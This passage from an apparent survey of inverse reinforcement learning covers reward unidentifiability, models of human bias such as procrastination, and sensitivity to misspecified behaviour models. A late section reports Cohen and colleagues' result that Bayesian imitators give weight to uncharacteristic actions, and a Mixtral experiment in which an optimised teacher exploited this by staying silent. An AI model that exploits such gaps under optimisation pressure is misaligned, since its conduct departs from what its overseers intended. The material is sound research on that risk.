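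In a simulated test, two demonstrators crossed a grid, each with wind from a different fixed direction. As the wind got stronger, the second principal angle grew and the inferred reward came closer to the true one. The inferred reward also transferred better to a third wind direction and to a windless grid with the controls rearranged.

### Letting the learner choose the environment

A robotics laboratory can easily change the weight or friction of an object, but every demonstration takes a skilled operator's time, so it makes sense to choose the conditions of each one carefully. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) was an early proposal to do this. It showed that an experimenter who can create any environment needs only a few to remove all the ambiguity that experiments can remove. If the experimenter has a restricted choice of environments and a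 fixed budget, picking the most informative environment at each step comes close to the best possible plan.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the first such method with a guarantee on how many demonstrations it needs for transfer. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the learner can choose from a fixed list of transition laws. The method has a warm-up phase, which is the first step below, and then an active phase:

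1. Ask for demonstrations under each available law in turn, and estimate the weights.
2. Use the estimate to calculate how strongly the demonstrator's behaviour under each law would depend on each combination of weights.
3. Choose the law that would reveal most about the combinations that the records so far leave uncertain.
4. Ask for a demonstration under that law, update the weights and return to step 2.

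The warm-up is there because step 2 relies on the estimated weights, which are unreliable at first. After the warm-up, the largest loss under any law on the list shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of rounds. The length of the list affects the warm-up but not this rate. By contrast, if only one law in 100 is informative, a learner that keeps cycling through the list uses 99% of its demonstrations on uninformative laws.

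For a law that isn't on the list, the guarantee has a second term, which covers the combinations of weights that matter under the new law but don't affect behaviour under any law on the list. More demonstrations don't reduce this term, however well the learner chooses them, so reducing it requires a different list.

Villin and colleagues tested the method on random problems with 20 states, 5 actions and 10 available laws. When the laws were equivalent, choosing between them brought no benefit and plain imitation did about as well as IRL. The choice mattered most when some laws were similar and others unusual. The table shows the worst loss, multiplied by 100, over 1,000 new laws after 100 demonstrations:

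| | Evenly varied training laws | Unevenly varied training laws |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier environment-design method | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| IRL, each law in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL, one law only | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning, one law only | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Imitation made robust to varied laws | 4.91 | 24.47 |

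With demonstrations from a single law, the inferred reward transferred worse than the cloned policy. In the first column, most of the improvement came from observing several laws, and choosing them actively added little. In the second column, taking the laws in turn was hardly better than cloning, and most of the improvement came from choosing them actively.

The largest reduction in demonstrations came in a navigation task with 100 mazes. Active choice without a warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to reach the loss that taking the mazes in turn reached with 100, hence the figure of up to five times fewer. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60. The guarantee applies only to the version with a warm-up, and Villin and colleagues conclude that their theory requires a longer warm-up than the learner needs.

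The learner often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. A noisy demonstrator who can't reach a goal wanders without favouring any direction, which shows that it values all the reachable squares equally. This inference depends heavily on the assumed model of behaviour. The simulated demonstrators followed that model exactly, with a known amount of noise, but a person in an unsolvable maze might stop moving.

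### Which mornings to record

We learn little about *c* from the courier's record because the bridge is so fast that she would take it for any *c* above −15. Suppose that traffic slows the crossing to 29 minutes one morning, and she knows this before she leaves. The bridge is now worth −29 + *c*, the ring road −25 and the back road −30 + *c*. The bridge is still worth more than the back road, so she takes the bridge if *c* is above 4 and the ring road if it is below 4.

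If she takes the ring road that morning, she will also take it when the bridge closes, which requires only that *c* is below 5. If she takes the bridge, she will take the ring road after the closure only if *c* is between 4 and 5. Under the earlier prior, where all values from −20 to 20 were equally likely, her usual record gave a 43% probability that she would take the back road after the closure. Seeing her take the slow bridge once raises that probability to 15/16, or 94%, without our having to close the bridge.

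A crossing of *m* minutes, for *m* up to 30, tests whether *c* is above *m* − 25. To learn *c* for general use, we would start with a crossing of 27.5 minutes, which tests the middle of the remaining range, −15 to 20. To forecast the closure, we should test as close to 5 as possible, because the forecast is the same whether *c* is −10 or 0.

A courier who makes mistakes has to be observed on more than one slow morning. On the earlier assumption that 5 minutes is the scale of her mistakes, she takes the ring road on 4.7% of ordinary mornings if *c* is 0 and on 0.7% if *c* is 10. On slow mornings, she takes it 55% and 14% of the time, respectively. A slow morning provides about ten times as much evidence as an ordinary one for telling these two values apart. Her records may already include some slow mornings, so it is worth checking them against old traffic reports before arranging new demonstrations.

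Slow bridge crossings alone can't show how far above 5 her *c* is. Once the bridge takes more than 30 minutes, the back road is the faster way to pass a café, and her choice between the back road and the ring road again depends only on whether *c* exceeds 5. This is a small example of the error that Villin and colleagues' method can't remove. To find out whether she would ride an extra 15 minutes for a café, we need a morning when both café roads are slow, such as 40 minutes by the bridge and 45 by the back road.

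## Choosing a model of the agent's mistakes

IRL must assume a behavioural model, and the choice of model determines which recorded actions count as evidence of preference and which as mistakes. The courier took the back road on 17 of her 1,000 recorded mornings. If we assume she always acts optimally, no value of *c* can explain those trips, but under a noisy model they count as mistakes.

### Three standard models

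Skalse and Abate note that most IRL algorithms assume perfect optimality, maximum causal entropy or *softmax choice*. Softmax choice, also called Boltzmann rationality, is the likelihood used in Bayesian IRL. Under maximum causal entropy, the agent in effect maximises its reward plus a bonus at each step. The bonus is the entropy of the agent's choice at that step times the scale of its mistakes.

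An example adapted from Skalse and Abate shows how the models differ. A traveller can take a direct train, which takes 60 minutes, or change trains on the way, which takes 58 minutes if she goes to the right platform and 78 if she goes to the wrong one. The direct train has two carriages, which arrive together. The scale of her mistakes is 5 minutes.

If she were a perfect optimiser, she would change trains every time, so a single trip on the direct train would mean that she likes something else about it. With softmax choice, she compares 58 minutes for changing with 60 for the direct train, as if she were certain to find the right platform, and changes on 60% of trips. Her mistakes are random, and worse mistakes are rarer.

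Under maximum causal entropy, the free choice of carriage adds 5 × log 2, or 3.5 minutes, to the value of the direct train. The choice of platform adds only 0.1 minutes, because one platform is so much worse. The direct train now has the higher value, and she takes it on 57% of trips. The model roughly captures a sensible habit of avoiding plans that one mistake would ruin. Oddly, it also means that she would take a direct train with ten identical carriages on 87% of trips.

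None of these models allows for an agent that repeatedly makes the same serious mistake. If a person does so, fitting the model means counting either the mistake as something the person wants or most of the person's behaviour as noise.

### The procrastinator and the 99 dull days

Steinhardt and Evans show both outcomes in one simulation. Alice has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Doing it lowers her utility by 1, and finishing brings a reward *R* later, minus a tiny amount for each day she delays. A rational agent would do the task on day 1 or never. Alice waits eight days and does it on the ninth.

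They fitted two models to her choices. One assumed she was optimal apart from an unknown amount of softmax noise. After she had waited six days, this model gave a very high probability to *R* being less than 1, which would mean that the paper isn't worth the work to her. When she finished on day 9, its estimate of *R* jumped back to just above the starting value, because the model could explain the whole sequence only as very noisy behaviour.

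The other model also allowed for *hyperbolic discounting*, which gives something *d* days away a weight of 1/(1 + *kd*). Suppose *k* = 1, *R* = 10 and the reward arrives four days after the work. Working today is worth −1 + 10/5 = 1 to Alice, and working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 10/6 ≈ 1.17. She decides to work tomorrow, and the next morning she faces the same comparison. On day 9 she can't postpone any further, and she does the work because it is still worth more to her than giving up. The model with hyperbolic discounting never assigned a high probability to her not caring. An assistant relying on the first model on day 6 might have cancelled the paper, although in this example she values it ten times as much as she dislikes the work.

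In their other example, somebody spends 99 days on boring work to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model with the person's real motive could reach 100%, but if it wrongly predicts two days off along the way, it scores 98% and ranks below the first model. If the goal is then cancelled on day 50, the person stops, but the first model predicts another 50 days of boring work.

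A model can therefore fit the record and still have the wrong utility function. A large error about what someone wants may affect very few predictions, and the share affected shrinks as the plan gets longer. A closer look at how the person works may not reveal the goal either. Steinhardt and Evans accept that it is reasonable to expect it would, but point to language modelling, where models that ignored the tree structure of grammar predicted the next word better than models built around it. They suggest identifying the few predictions most closely tied to the reward, such as the one for day 100 here, and focusing on getting those right.

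The same kind of error can come from misjudging what the agent can do or knows. If we believe that someone could have taken an action that was impossible for them, we may infer a strong wish to avoid it. If we assume that a person remembers their passwords when they keep forgetting them, we may infer that they enjoy resetting them. Gaps in the data add to the problem. For example, a web service may record a student reading course notes every evening but not the exam or job the student was preparing for.

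### Why simplicity doesn't separate preferences from mistakes

Instead of assuming a behavioural model, we could infer it together with the reward function and choose the simplest combination that fits the agent's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this doesn't work. They define a *planner* as a function that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill and biases. They assume that the learner already knows the agent's policy in every state, so further observation can't help. They then ask whether the learner can split that policy into a planner and a reward function.

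Without a preference for simplicity, every reward function fits the agent's behaviour, because we can pair it with a planner that ignores the reward and always returns the observed policy. Acting on a guess can then lead to very high regret. For any policy the learner might follow, its regret under *R* and its regret under −*R* add up to the gap in value between the best and worst policies for *R*, so at least one of them is half that gap or more. We can't tell from the agent's behaviour whether the true reward is *R* or −*R*.

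Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. The table lists four pairs that fit the courier's behaviour as well as the true pair does.

| Planner | Reward function | What it says about the courier |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and returns her policy | Zero everywhere | She wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever her policy does, 0 for anything else | She values each action for its own sake |
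| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever her policy does, 0 for anything else | She dislikes everything she does and always picks what she dislikes most |
| The true planner, reversed | The true reward, negated | She wants the opposite of what she seems to want and fails to get it |

The first three pairs are degenerate, but they are close to the simplest possible. Running a pair's planner on its reward function produces the policy, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Each of these three can be written as that program plus a few lines. The fourth is the true pair with two minus signs added, so it is about as simple as the true pair.

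The proof assumes a programming language in which these operations are short. It fails in a contrived language that represents the true pair with a single symbol, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. A simplicity criterion that counts running time as well as length also fails, according to a proof that Armstrong and Mindermann only sketch. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone or the reward alone doesn't help either, because each degenerate pair has a trivial planner or a trivial reward.

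The further claim that the true pair is more complex than the degenerate ones is only a conjecture. The argument for it is that the true pair must specify the size of every bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational. But the main conclusion doesn't need the conjecture. Even if it is false, the true pair only ties with the degenerate pairs in simplicity, and it still ties with its own negative.

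The theorem is only about simplicity, and people do infer each other's wishes, often reaching similar conclusions. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about likely preferences and reasonable behaviour that they didn't learn from observation. One such assumption isn't enough to find the truth. Assuming that the courier is good at getting what she wants excludes the last two rows of the table, but not the first two, under which she is perfectly rational. To exclude the first two, we also have to assume something about the reward, for instance that it depends only on minutes and cafés.

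Evidence about how someone decides could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player with a strong hand who calls her opponent's bet. She may want his money and have worked out the odds, or she may want him to win and have concluded from his confidence that he will. Her action is the same under these opposite reward functions, but her reasoning differs. Using that reasoning as evidence requires knowing what the quantities in her head represent, which is also a hard problem.

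### A complete table of human behaviour

In 2015 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a less formal argument for a similar conclusion. He imagined having a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations, and a computer with unlimited power. The *easy goal inference problem* is to use these to find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano considered this problem wide open.

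The table includes the person's answer to every question about her own preferences, since hearing a question is an observation. But her answers are behaviour too, and can also be mistaken. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people describe their values differently depending on the order of the questions.

Christiano argues that a perfectly accurate model of a person lets a machine imitate her exactly but do no better than she does. To do better, the machine has to know which parts of her behaviour to leave out, and it can learn this only from a model of her mistakes. He therefore calls the error model "the main affair" rather than an afterthought. Accuracy, the usual standard for a model, can't be used to choose the error model, because a good and a bad way of dividing her behaviour into aims and errors can predict exactly the same actions. He also doubts that describing how people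 depart from rationality is any easier than describing all of their behaviour.

This doesn't prove that the problem has no solution, and Christiano made an exception for narrow tasks in which people are roughly rational and a simple error model is roughly right. His example was driving from one place to another, whereas he expected the approach to fail for designing a city. The later success of IRL in Google Maps is consistent with that. How well IRL can work beyond such tasks depends on how much we have to assume and how much harm a slightly wrong assumption does.

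### Learning the mistakes from tasks with known rewards

If we know what somebody wants in some tasks, we can learn what mistakes they make there and use this to interpret their behaviour in other tasks. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) tested this with twelve simulated demonstrators. One was optimal, five were biased, and the other six were noisy versions of these. Of the five biased demonstrators, two discounted hyperbolically, one looked only a few steps ahead, one was overconfident that its moves would go as intended, and one was underconfident.

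The demonstrators moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or penalty. Shah and colleagues trained a neural network on 7,000 grids with known rewards to plan as the demonstrator did. They then kept the network fixed and searched for the rewards that best explained the demonstrator's behaviour in 1,000 other grids. They compared this method with several alternatives. The first column of results shows the share of the maximum possible true reward that a perfect planner earned when it planned for the inferred reward. The second shows how often each method predicted the demonstrator's action after the walls had moved. Both are averages over the twelve demonstrators.

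| How the method modelled the demonstrator | Reward earned | Actions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to plan optimally | 67.0% | 58.8% |
| Network trained to plan with softmax noise | 79.7% | 59.4% |
| Network trained on tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 60.0% |
| Network and rewards learned together, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% | 61.2% |
| Network and rewards learned together from scratch | 2.6% | 69.1% |
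| Exact planning formula that assumes optimality | 71.9% | 24.1% |

Learning from scratch gave the best predictions but the worst inferred rewards. This is the problem from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem in practice, because nothing in the training required the network to treat a high reward as something the demonstrator was trying to get. The predictions were for altered grids, so even accurate predictions in new conditions don't show that the inferred reward is right. Starting from an optimal planner fixed most of this, even though doing so makes only a rough assumption that the demonstrator is fairly competent.

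Shah and colleagues concluded that learning the biases helped, but that replacing exact planning with a neural network lost more than this gained. Their detailed results support this only for the six demonstrators without noise. For these, the exact formula ignored the biases but still earned between 87.5% and 98.9%, and it beat the network trained on known rewards every time. For a demonstrator whose only fault was softmax noise, the exact formula earned 8.7% and the network 91.4%. Ignoring noise therefore reduced performance more than ignoring bias did. The grids may have made bias unusually harmless, because a biased demonstrator who eventually stops on the best square still reveals where it is.

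The method also assumes that a demonstrator plans the same way in every task. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. For example, watching a courier who is paid by the minute for a week would show us how well she judges travel times, but not how well she resists the temptation to stop at a café.

### How much a small error matters

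No model of human mistakes will be exactly right, and a small error in the model can produce a large error in the inferred reward function. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that for any set of records with continuous actions, there can be a demonstrator who differs as little as we like from the assumed model in every state, yet whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The proof constructs this demonstrator by changing the probabilities of exactly the actions that appear in the records, a coincidence that Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

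They also proved a more hopeful result:

average squared error in the reward's parameters ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the assumed model and the demonstrator

Here *c* is a positive constant, not the courier's café, that measures how strongly the log-probability of each action curves downwards as the parameters change. Roughly, this condition rules out an action that becomes less likely as some reward rises and then becomes more likely again. Many natural biases satisfy the condition, but Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that violates it.

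For a demonstrator with false beliefs about the transition law, the divergence is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × (error in the beliefs) / (1 − γ)²

With five actions, rewards of up to 1 and γ = 0.9, a model error of 0.01 gives a limit of 10 on the divergence. Guessing among the five actions at random has a divergence of at most log 5, or about 1.6, so the formula guarantees very little here. The limit does shrink in proportion to the model's error.

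Hong and colleagues' experiments were more encouraging than the formula. Ten people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues cloned the players' combined play and treated the clone as the true human policy. They then inferred the pad's position using behavioural models that ranged from near-optimal play to the clone itself. The closer the model was to the clone, the smaller the error. But they had to infer only one number, and inferring a whole reward function leaves far more room for error.

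Skalse and Abate worked out exactly which errors each standard model tolerates when the reward function may take any form. A learner that assumes perfect optimality has no guarantee if the demonstrator departs from it in any way. A learner that assumes softmax choice still finds the best policy for the old environment as long as, in every state, the demonstrator sometimes takes each action and takes the best one most often. To rank every policy correctly, it can be wrong only about the amount of noise. Similarly, a learner that assumes maximum causal entropy ranks every policy correctly only if it is wrong about nothing except the size of the entropy bonus.

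The condition for softmax choice explains why procrastination is so misleading. On each of the first eight days, the best action is to work, but Alice waits. The train traveller who follows maximum causal entropy also violates the condition, because she usually takes the direct train even though changing trains is 2 minutes faster. An analyst who assumes softmax choice would infer that the direct train is worth 1.4 minutes more to her than the other route.

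All three models fail if the learner has even a slightly wrong discount factor or transition law. The inferred reward can then be nearly unrelated to the true one, for the same reason that potential shaping stops being harmless when either of them changes. Hong and colleagues proved that a small error in the discount factor has a limited effect, but they assumed that only one setting of the parameters fits the demonstrator. Skalse and Abate allow every reward function, including those with enormous bonuses that almost cancel.

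Skalse and Abate also object to measuring the error by the distance between parameters. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for passing a café are numerically close but represent opposite preferences. But their own theorem that tiny changes in behaviour can mislead any continuous model relies on reward functions very close to zero, which they expect to be rare. Together, the two sets of results favour fitting a reward function with few features and a limited range. Such a function is less sensitive to errors in the behavioural model, but it can't reveal a preference that its features leave out.

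### Limiting the size of the mistakes instead of their form

Another option is to assume how serious a demonstrator's mistakes are without assuming what kind they are. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) does this for several imperfect demonstrators with the same aims. For each one, the user sets a limit ε on how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. The method keeps only the reward functions under which every demonstrator stays within its limit.

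This would have helped with the courier who took the ring road after the closure, even if we didn't know that she did so because of a false belief about the café on the back road. Her *c* was 10, but assuming that she was optimal put it at 5 or less. If we allow her to lose up to 5 minutes, we infer only that *c* is at most 10, which is true. Suppose a colleague with the same tastes takes the back road, and we allow him to lose up to 2 minutes. His choice then implies that *c* is at least 3, so the two choices together place it between 3 and 10.

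Kim and colleagues proved that their method can recover the right reward functions even if no demonstrator is close to optimal, as long as the demonstrators together cover enough of the task. In one test, a grid contained 20 shortcuts and each demonstrator knew only one. The score measured how far truly optimal behaviour fell short under the inferred reward, so zero is ideal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, their method's score fell from 0.389 to 0.043. Maximum-entropy IRL barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550, because it fitted the pooled behaviour, in which most demonstrators walked past most shortcuts.

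In another experiment, a small language model was trained to score solutions to arithmetic problems. Each of five demonstrators could use only one of five tools correctly. The learned scores ranked a perfect solution above a nearly perfect one 70.2% of the time on average, compared with 32.3% for an older method, maximum-entropy IRL. Scoring every solution the same would have given 50%, so maximum-entropy IRL had learned to reward some of the mistakes.

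The user has to supply the limits, which are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. If we had allowed the courier to lose only 3 minutes, we would have excluded her true *c*. If we had allowed 30, we would have learned almost nothing from her choice. When nobody knows the limits, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous ones and tightening them while checking performance on held-out data. But a check based on predicting behaviour can't distinguish good limits from bad ones, for the reasons shown in Shah and colleagues' table. A constant reward function also satisfies any limit. To avoid choosing one, the method picks the reward function that best separates the demonstrators from a baseline policy that the user knows, or assumes, to be much worse.

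### Where a policy model avoids the problem

Prediction does not require separating an agent's aims from its mistakes. By the argument in *Occam's razor*, we cannot tell whether the courier wants short trips or wants long ones and always fails to get them, but both explanations give the same forecast. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about that paper, points out that any two theories with identical predictions are interchangeable for prediction. A policy model needs neither explanation, but it avoids the problem only in conditions like those in the records. If Alice's next deadline is 14 days away, hyperbolic discounting implies that she will finish on day 14, but a policy model trained only on nine-day deadlines has no data on the extra days.

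A policy model also avoids the problem when it takes over a job and only has to do it as well as the demonstrator. It copies the demonstrator's mistakes along with everything else, so it does no worse than the person it replaces.

If the demonstrator's mistakes are random, a policy model can do better than the demonstrator without a reward function by always taking the demonstrator's most frequent action in each state, which avoids the occasional slips. Under Skalse and Abate's condition for softmax choice, the most frequent action is the best one in every state, so this rule is optimal in the old environment. IRL with a softmax model is therefore guaranteed to find the best policy there only when a policy model could find it too.

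Neither method can correct a mistake that the demonstrator makes most of the time. A clone of Alice leaves every paper until the last day, and a softmax model may imply that she doesn't want to write them. To help her finish earlier, a system needs an assumption that can't be learned from her choices, for example that her plan on day 1 to work the next day is a better guide to what she wants than her eight days of waiting.

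## Deciding what to do when several utility functions still fit

When the bridge closes, a route planner may have to send the courier down one of the other roads before anyone has found out her *c*. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) points out that several reward functions often fit equally well even with unlimited data. The planner therefore needs a rule for choosing a road based on the whole feasible set of reward functions.

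### Any member, the worst case or the average

Suppose other evidence has narrowed *c* to 0, 2 or 11 minutes, all equally likely. The ring road is worth −25 and the back road −30 + *c*, so the regrets in minutes are:

| Road taken | *c* = 0 | *c* = 2 | *c* = 11 | Average | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring road | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Back road | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2.67 | 5 |

Lazzati and Metelli, in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, sort existing methods by the rule they follow. *Best-case* methods take any reward function that fits and plan with it. In this example, this leads to the ring road if the method happens to return 0 or 2, and to the back road if it returns 11. Such a method works well when it returns the true reward function, but Lazzati and Metelli consider it too optimistic.

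*Worst-case* methods minimise the largest regret, so they choose the back road, where it is 5, over the ring road, where it is 6. A planner that is allowed to choose at random can reduce the largest expected regret to 2.7 by sending the courier by the ring road with probability 5/11. These methods don't use the probabilities of the three values of *c*, so the answer would be the same if *c* = 11 had one chance in a thousand.

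*Average-case* methods minimise average regret, so they choose the ring road (2 against 2.67). A policy's regret is the best possible value minus the policy's own value. The best possible value doesn't depend on which policy we choose, so minimising average regret is the same as maximising average value. Value is a discounted sum of rewards, so a policy's average value over many reward functions equals its value under the average reward function. We can therefore average the reward functions first and plan only once. The courier's average *c* is 4.33, just below 5, so the ring road is the better choice.

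We should use the average to act on the courier's behalf, but it can be a poor guide to what she will do herself. If we replace 11 with 14, the average rises to 5.33 and the planner should send her by the back road. She would still choose the ring road under two of the three values, so the probability that she takes it remains 67%. To predict her choice, we should work out which road she would take under each value, then add up the probabilities of the values that lead to each road.

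Both the worst-case and the average rule need limits on the rewards. Her perfect record implies only that *c* is at least −15, with no upper limit. The regret of taking the ring road is therefore unlimited, while the regret of taking the back road is at most 20. Lazzati and Metelli give an example in which every policy has infinite worst-case regret, so the worst-case rule can't distinguish between them. Suppose we cap *c* and treat all values from −15 up to the cap as equally likely. Both rules then choose the ring road if the cap is below 25 and the back road if it is above 25, but her record doesn't determine the cap.

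A low regret in one situation also doesn't guarantee a low regret in the next. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) makes this point about minimising the worst regret over a fixed set of options. It aims to learn people's utility weights accurately enough to reuse them when the available policies change. For instance, if we learn that *c* is below 5, the ring road has no regret while the bridge is closed. But if the city then opens a 27-minute road past a café, the choice depends on whether *c* is above 2, which we still don't know.

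### Why an even prior over rewards favours some policies

The average rule needs a prior. When we know nothing about the demonstrator, the usual choice is a uniform prior over rewards between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli proved that this seemingly neutral prior makes some policies more likely than others before we have seen any behaviour.

Their example is equivalent to this one. A worker can stay at her present firm, which has one job for her, or move to another firm, where she can choose between two. She will keep the job she ends up in forever, and she is so patient that only that job matters to her. She has four possible policies, because a policy specifies both whether she moves and which job she would choose at the other firm, even if she stays. A neutral prior would give each policy a probability of 1/4. Under the even prior over rewards, each of the three jobs is equally likely to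 be the best, so she stays with probability only 1/3. The two policies in which she stays therefore get 1/6 each, and the two in which she moves get 1/3 each.

The bias can be more extreme when rewards depend only on the state. Suppose an agent in one of two rooms can stay or walk to the other. Walking back and forth for ever is optimal only if both rooms have exactly the same reward. The even prior gives that probability zero, so it rules out this behaviour even if we watch a demonstrator do it.

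The job example may not show a fault. A firm with more jobs is more likely to have the best one, and we might want a prior to reflect that. Lazzati and Metelli reject such a prior because they assume no knowledge of the demonstrator. But treating all policies equally is also a choice, and its effect depends on how we list the actions. If we count riding in the left and right lanes of the ring road as separate actions, more policies use the ring road, and together those policies get more weight.

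### The average of everything that fits

Their alternative puts limits on other quantities instead of the rewards. The *advantage* A(s, a) of an action is the value of taking it once and acting optimally afterwards, minus the value of acting optimally from the start. It is zero for the best action and negative for worse ones. Any reward function can be written as

R(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′) + A(s, a)

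where V is the optimal value of each state. For an optimal demonstrator, Lazzati and Metelli let V take any value within a range centred on zero, and let the advantage of each action that the policy doesn't take lie anywhere between a fixed negative number and zero. The formula stretches these ranges by different amounts for different policies, so they adjust the range of V to compensate. Every deterministic policy then corresponds to an equally large set of reward functions and has the same prior probability. They proved this only for the environment where the demonstrator acted, and it may fail in the new one.

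Once we have seen the demonstrator's policy, the average reward function follows almost immediately. V is as likely to be positive as negative, so it averages to zero and the first two terms disappear. The advantage is zero for the action that the demonstrator took and averages to the same negative number for every other action. Rescaling, which doesn't affect which policy is best, gives the *reward centroid*:

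- 1 for the demonstrator's action in a state that it visited
- 0 for any other action in that state
- 1 divided by the number of actions, for every action in a state that it never visited

For a demonstrator who follows maximum causal entropy, the centroid is log π(a | s). For softmax choice, it is the logarithm of the ratio of the action's probability to that of the most likely action in that state. Both results assume that the demonstrator visits every state.

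So the average of all the reward functions that explain the courier's record is 1 for taking the bridge and 0 for taking any other road, which only restates her policy and leaves the other two roads tied. If we assume that she cares only about minutes and cafés, and that *c* is equally likely to be anywhere from −15 to 20, the average of *c* is 2.5 and the planner chooses the ring road. The difference comes entirely from the assumption about what she cares about, and without one, averaging over utility functions is close to imitation.

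Fu and colleagues made the reward depend only on the state so that their method wouldn't learn log π as the reward. Lazzati and Metelli don't dispute that log π can fail in new environments, but argue that using it minimises average regret under their prior when no such restriction is justified.

The centroid is at least easy to estimate, because it depends only on which actions the demonstrator took and where. Nobody has to know the old transition law. For an optimal demonstrator, the number of runs that recovers it exactly with probability 1 − δ is

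log(number of visited states / δ) / p

where p is the chance that a single run passes through the least-visited of those states, and each run has at least as many steps as the environment has states. With 100 visited states, p = 10% and 95% confidence, that is about 76 runs.

Lazzati and Metelli illustrated the method on a 10-by-10 grid where an agent can move in four directions or stay put. In the new environment the controls were reversed, so pressing left moved the agent right. One demonstrator moved right for a few steps and then stopped. They compared the centroid's policy with a mimicking policy, chosen to match as closely as possible how often the demonstrator took each action in each cell. The two policies were quite similar, and both replayed the recorded actions as much as possible. They differed mainly in that the mimicking policy gave more weight to cells where the demonstrator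 had spent more time. Results were similar with noisy demonstrators.

Replaying the demonstrator's actions can fail when the controls are reversed. The centroid rewards the agent for pressing right in the cells where the demonstrator pressed right, even though pressing right now moves the agent left. A demonstrator who wanted to reach the cell where it stopped would press left instead. The simulations show what the method does, but they don't measure how well it serves a demonstrator with a known reward function. The method also stores a separate number for each state and action, so it can't yet handle large or continuous environments.

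### What a Bayesian imitator can't rule out

A policy model can also keep several candidate policies. A *Bayesian imitator* gives each one a prior weight, updates the weights by Bayes' rule as it observes the demonstrator, and predicts with the weighted average. In familiar situations, the policies that keep substantial weight agree. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that in unprecedented situations, such an imitator must assign some probability to actions the demonstrator would never take.

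They assume that the candidates include every policy a computer program can express, and that a program's prior weight halves with each extra bit of length. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Take any candidate that fits the record, and any event *E* that has never happened, such as the closure of the bridge.
2. Build a hybrid that copies the candidate until *E* happens and then switches to some other policy.
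3. The hybrid is also a program, so it is among the candidates. It is longer by some number of bits Δ, so its prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.
4. Until *E* happens, the two have made exactly the same predictions, so no amount of data has changed the ratio of their weights.
5. The same is true of every candidate. When *E* happens, hybrids that switch to this other policy therefore hold at least a share 2^(−Δ) of the total weight.

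For any course of action from then on,

P(imitator follows it) ≥ 2^(−Δ) × P(the other policy follows it)

In the theorem, the other policy pursues some utility function *U*, and Δ = K(E) + K(U) + K(u) + d. K is Kolmogorov complexity in bits, *u* sets how well the policy must score on *U*, and *d* is a small constant for the code that joins the parts.

Suppose the courier would never go home without delivering her parcel. A program that takes the bridge every day, but goes home the first time it is closed, fits her record as well as any other. If the switch adds 20 bits to the program, the imitator must give going home a probability of at least about one in a million. The same bound applies to the whole course of action after the switch, even a thousand steps of uncharacteristic behaviour, because the program needs the extra bits only once.

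The length of the record doesn't appear in the bound. As the record grows, only more complicated events remain unprecedented, but this happens extremely slowly, because reaching a particular date is also an event and some distant dates have very short descriptions. Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

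The theorem describes an ideal predictor that no computer can run exactly. A narrower set of candidates may exclude the hybrids, but it may also exclude the demonstrator's policy. Using utility functions instead of policies doesn't avoid the problem, since a reward function can also have a clause that takes effect only when the bridge closes. A one-in-a-million probability is a reasonable forecast for something we can't exclude, and it becomes a problem mainly when someone searches for actions that the imitator considers merely possible.

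Cohen and colleagues did such a search with Mixtral, an open language model from 2023. They trained a program to write a teacher's side of a conversation, rewarding it when the student's replies sounded positive and limiting how far it could depart from Mixtral's predictions. Even under the tighter limit, which corresponds to a factor of about 22,000 in probability for the whole conversation, the teacher often said nothing. Cohen and colleagues doubt that one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence, though they didn't count such conversations in real data. If they are right, Mixtral overestimated the probability of this simple behaviour, as the theory would suggest.

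### An imitator that asks for help

Averaging the candidates gives some probability to any action that one of them might take. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, use the lowest probability instead, and ask the demonstrator when the candidates disagree. At each step:

1. Rank the candidate policies by their current weight.
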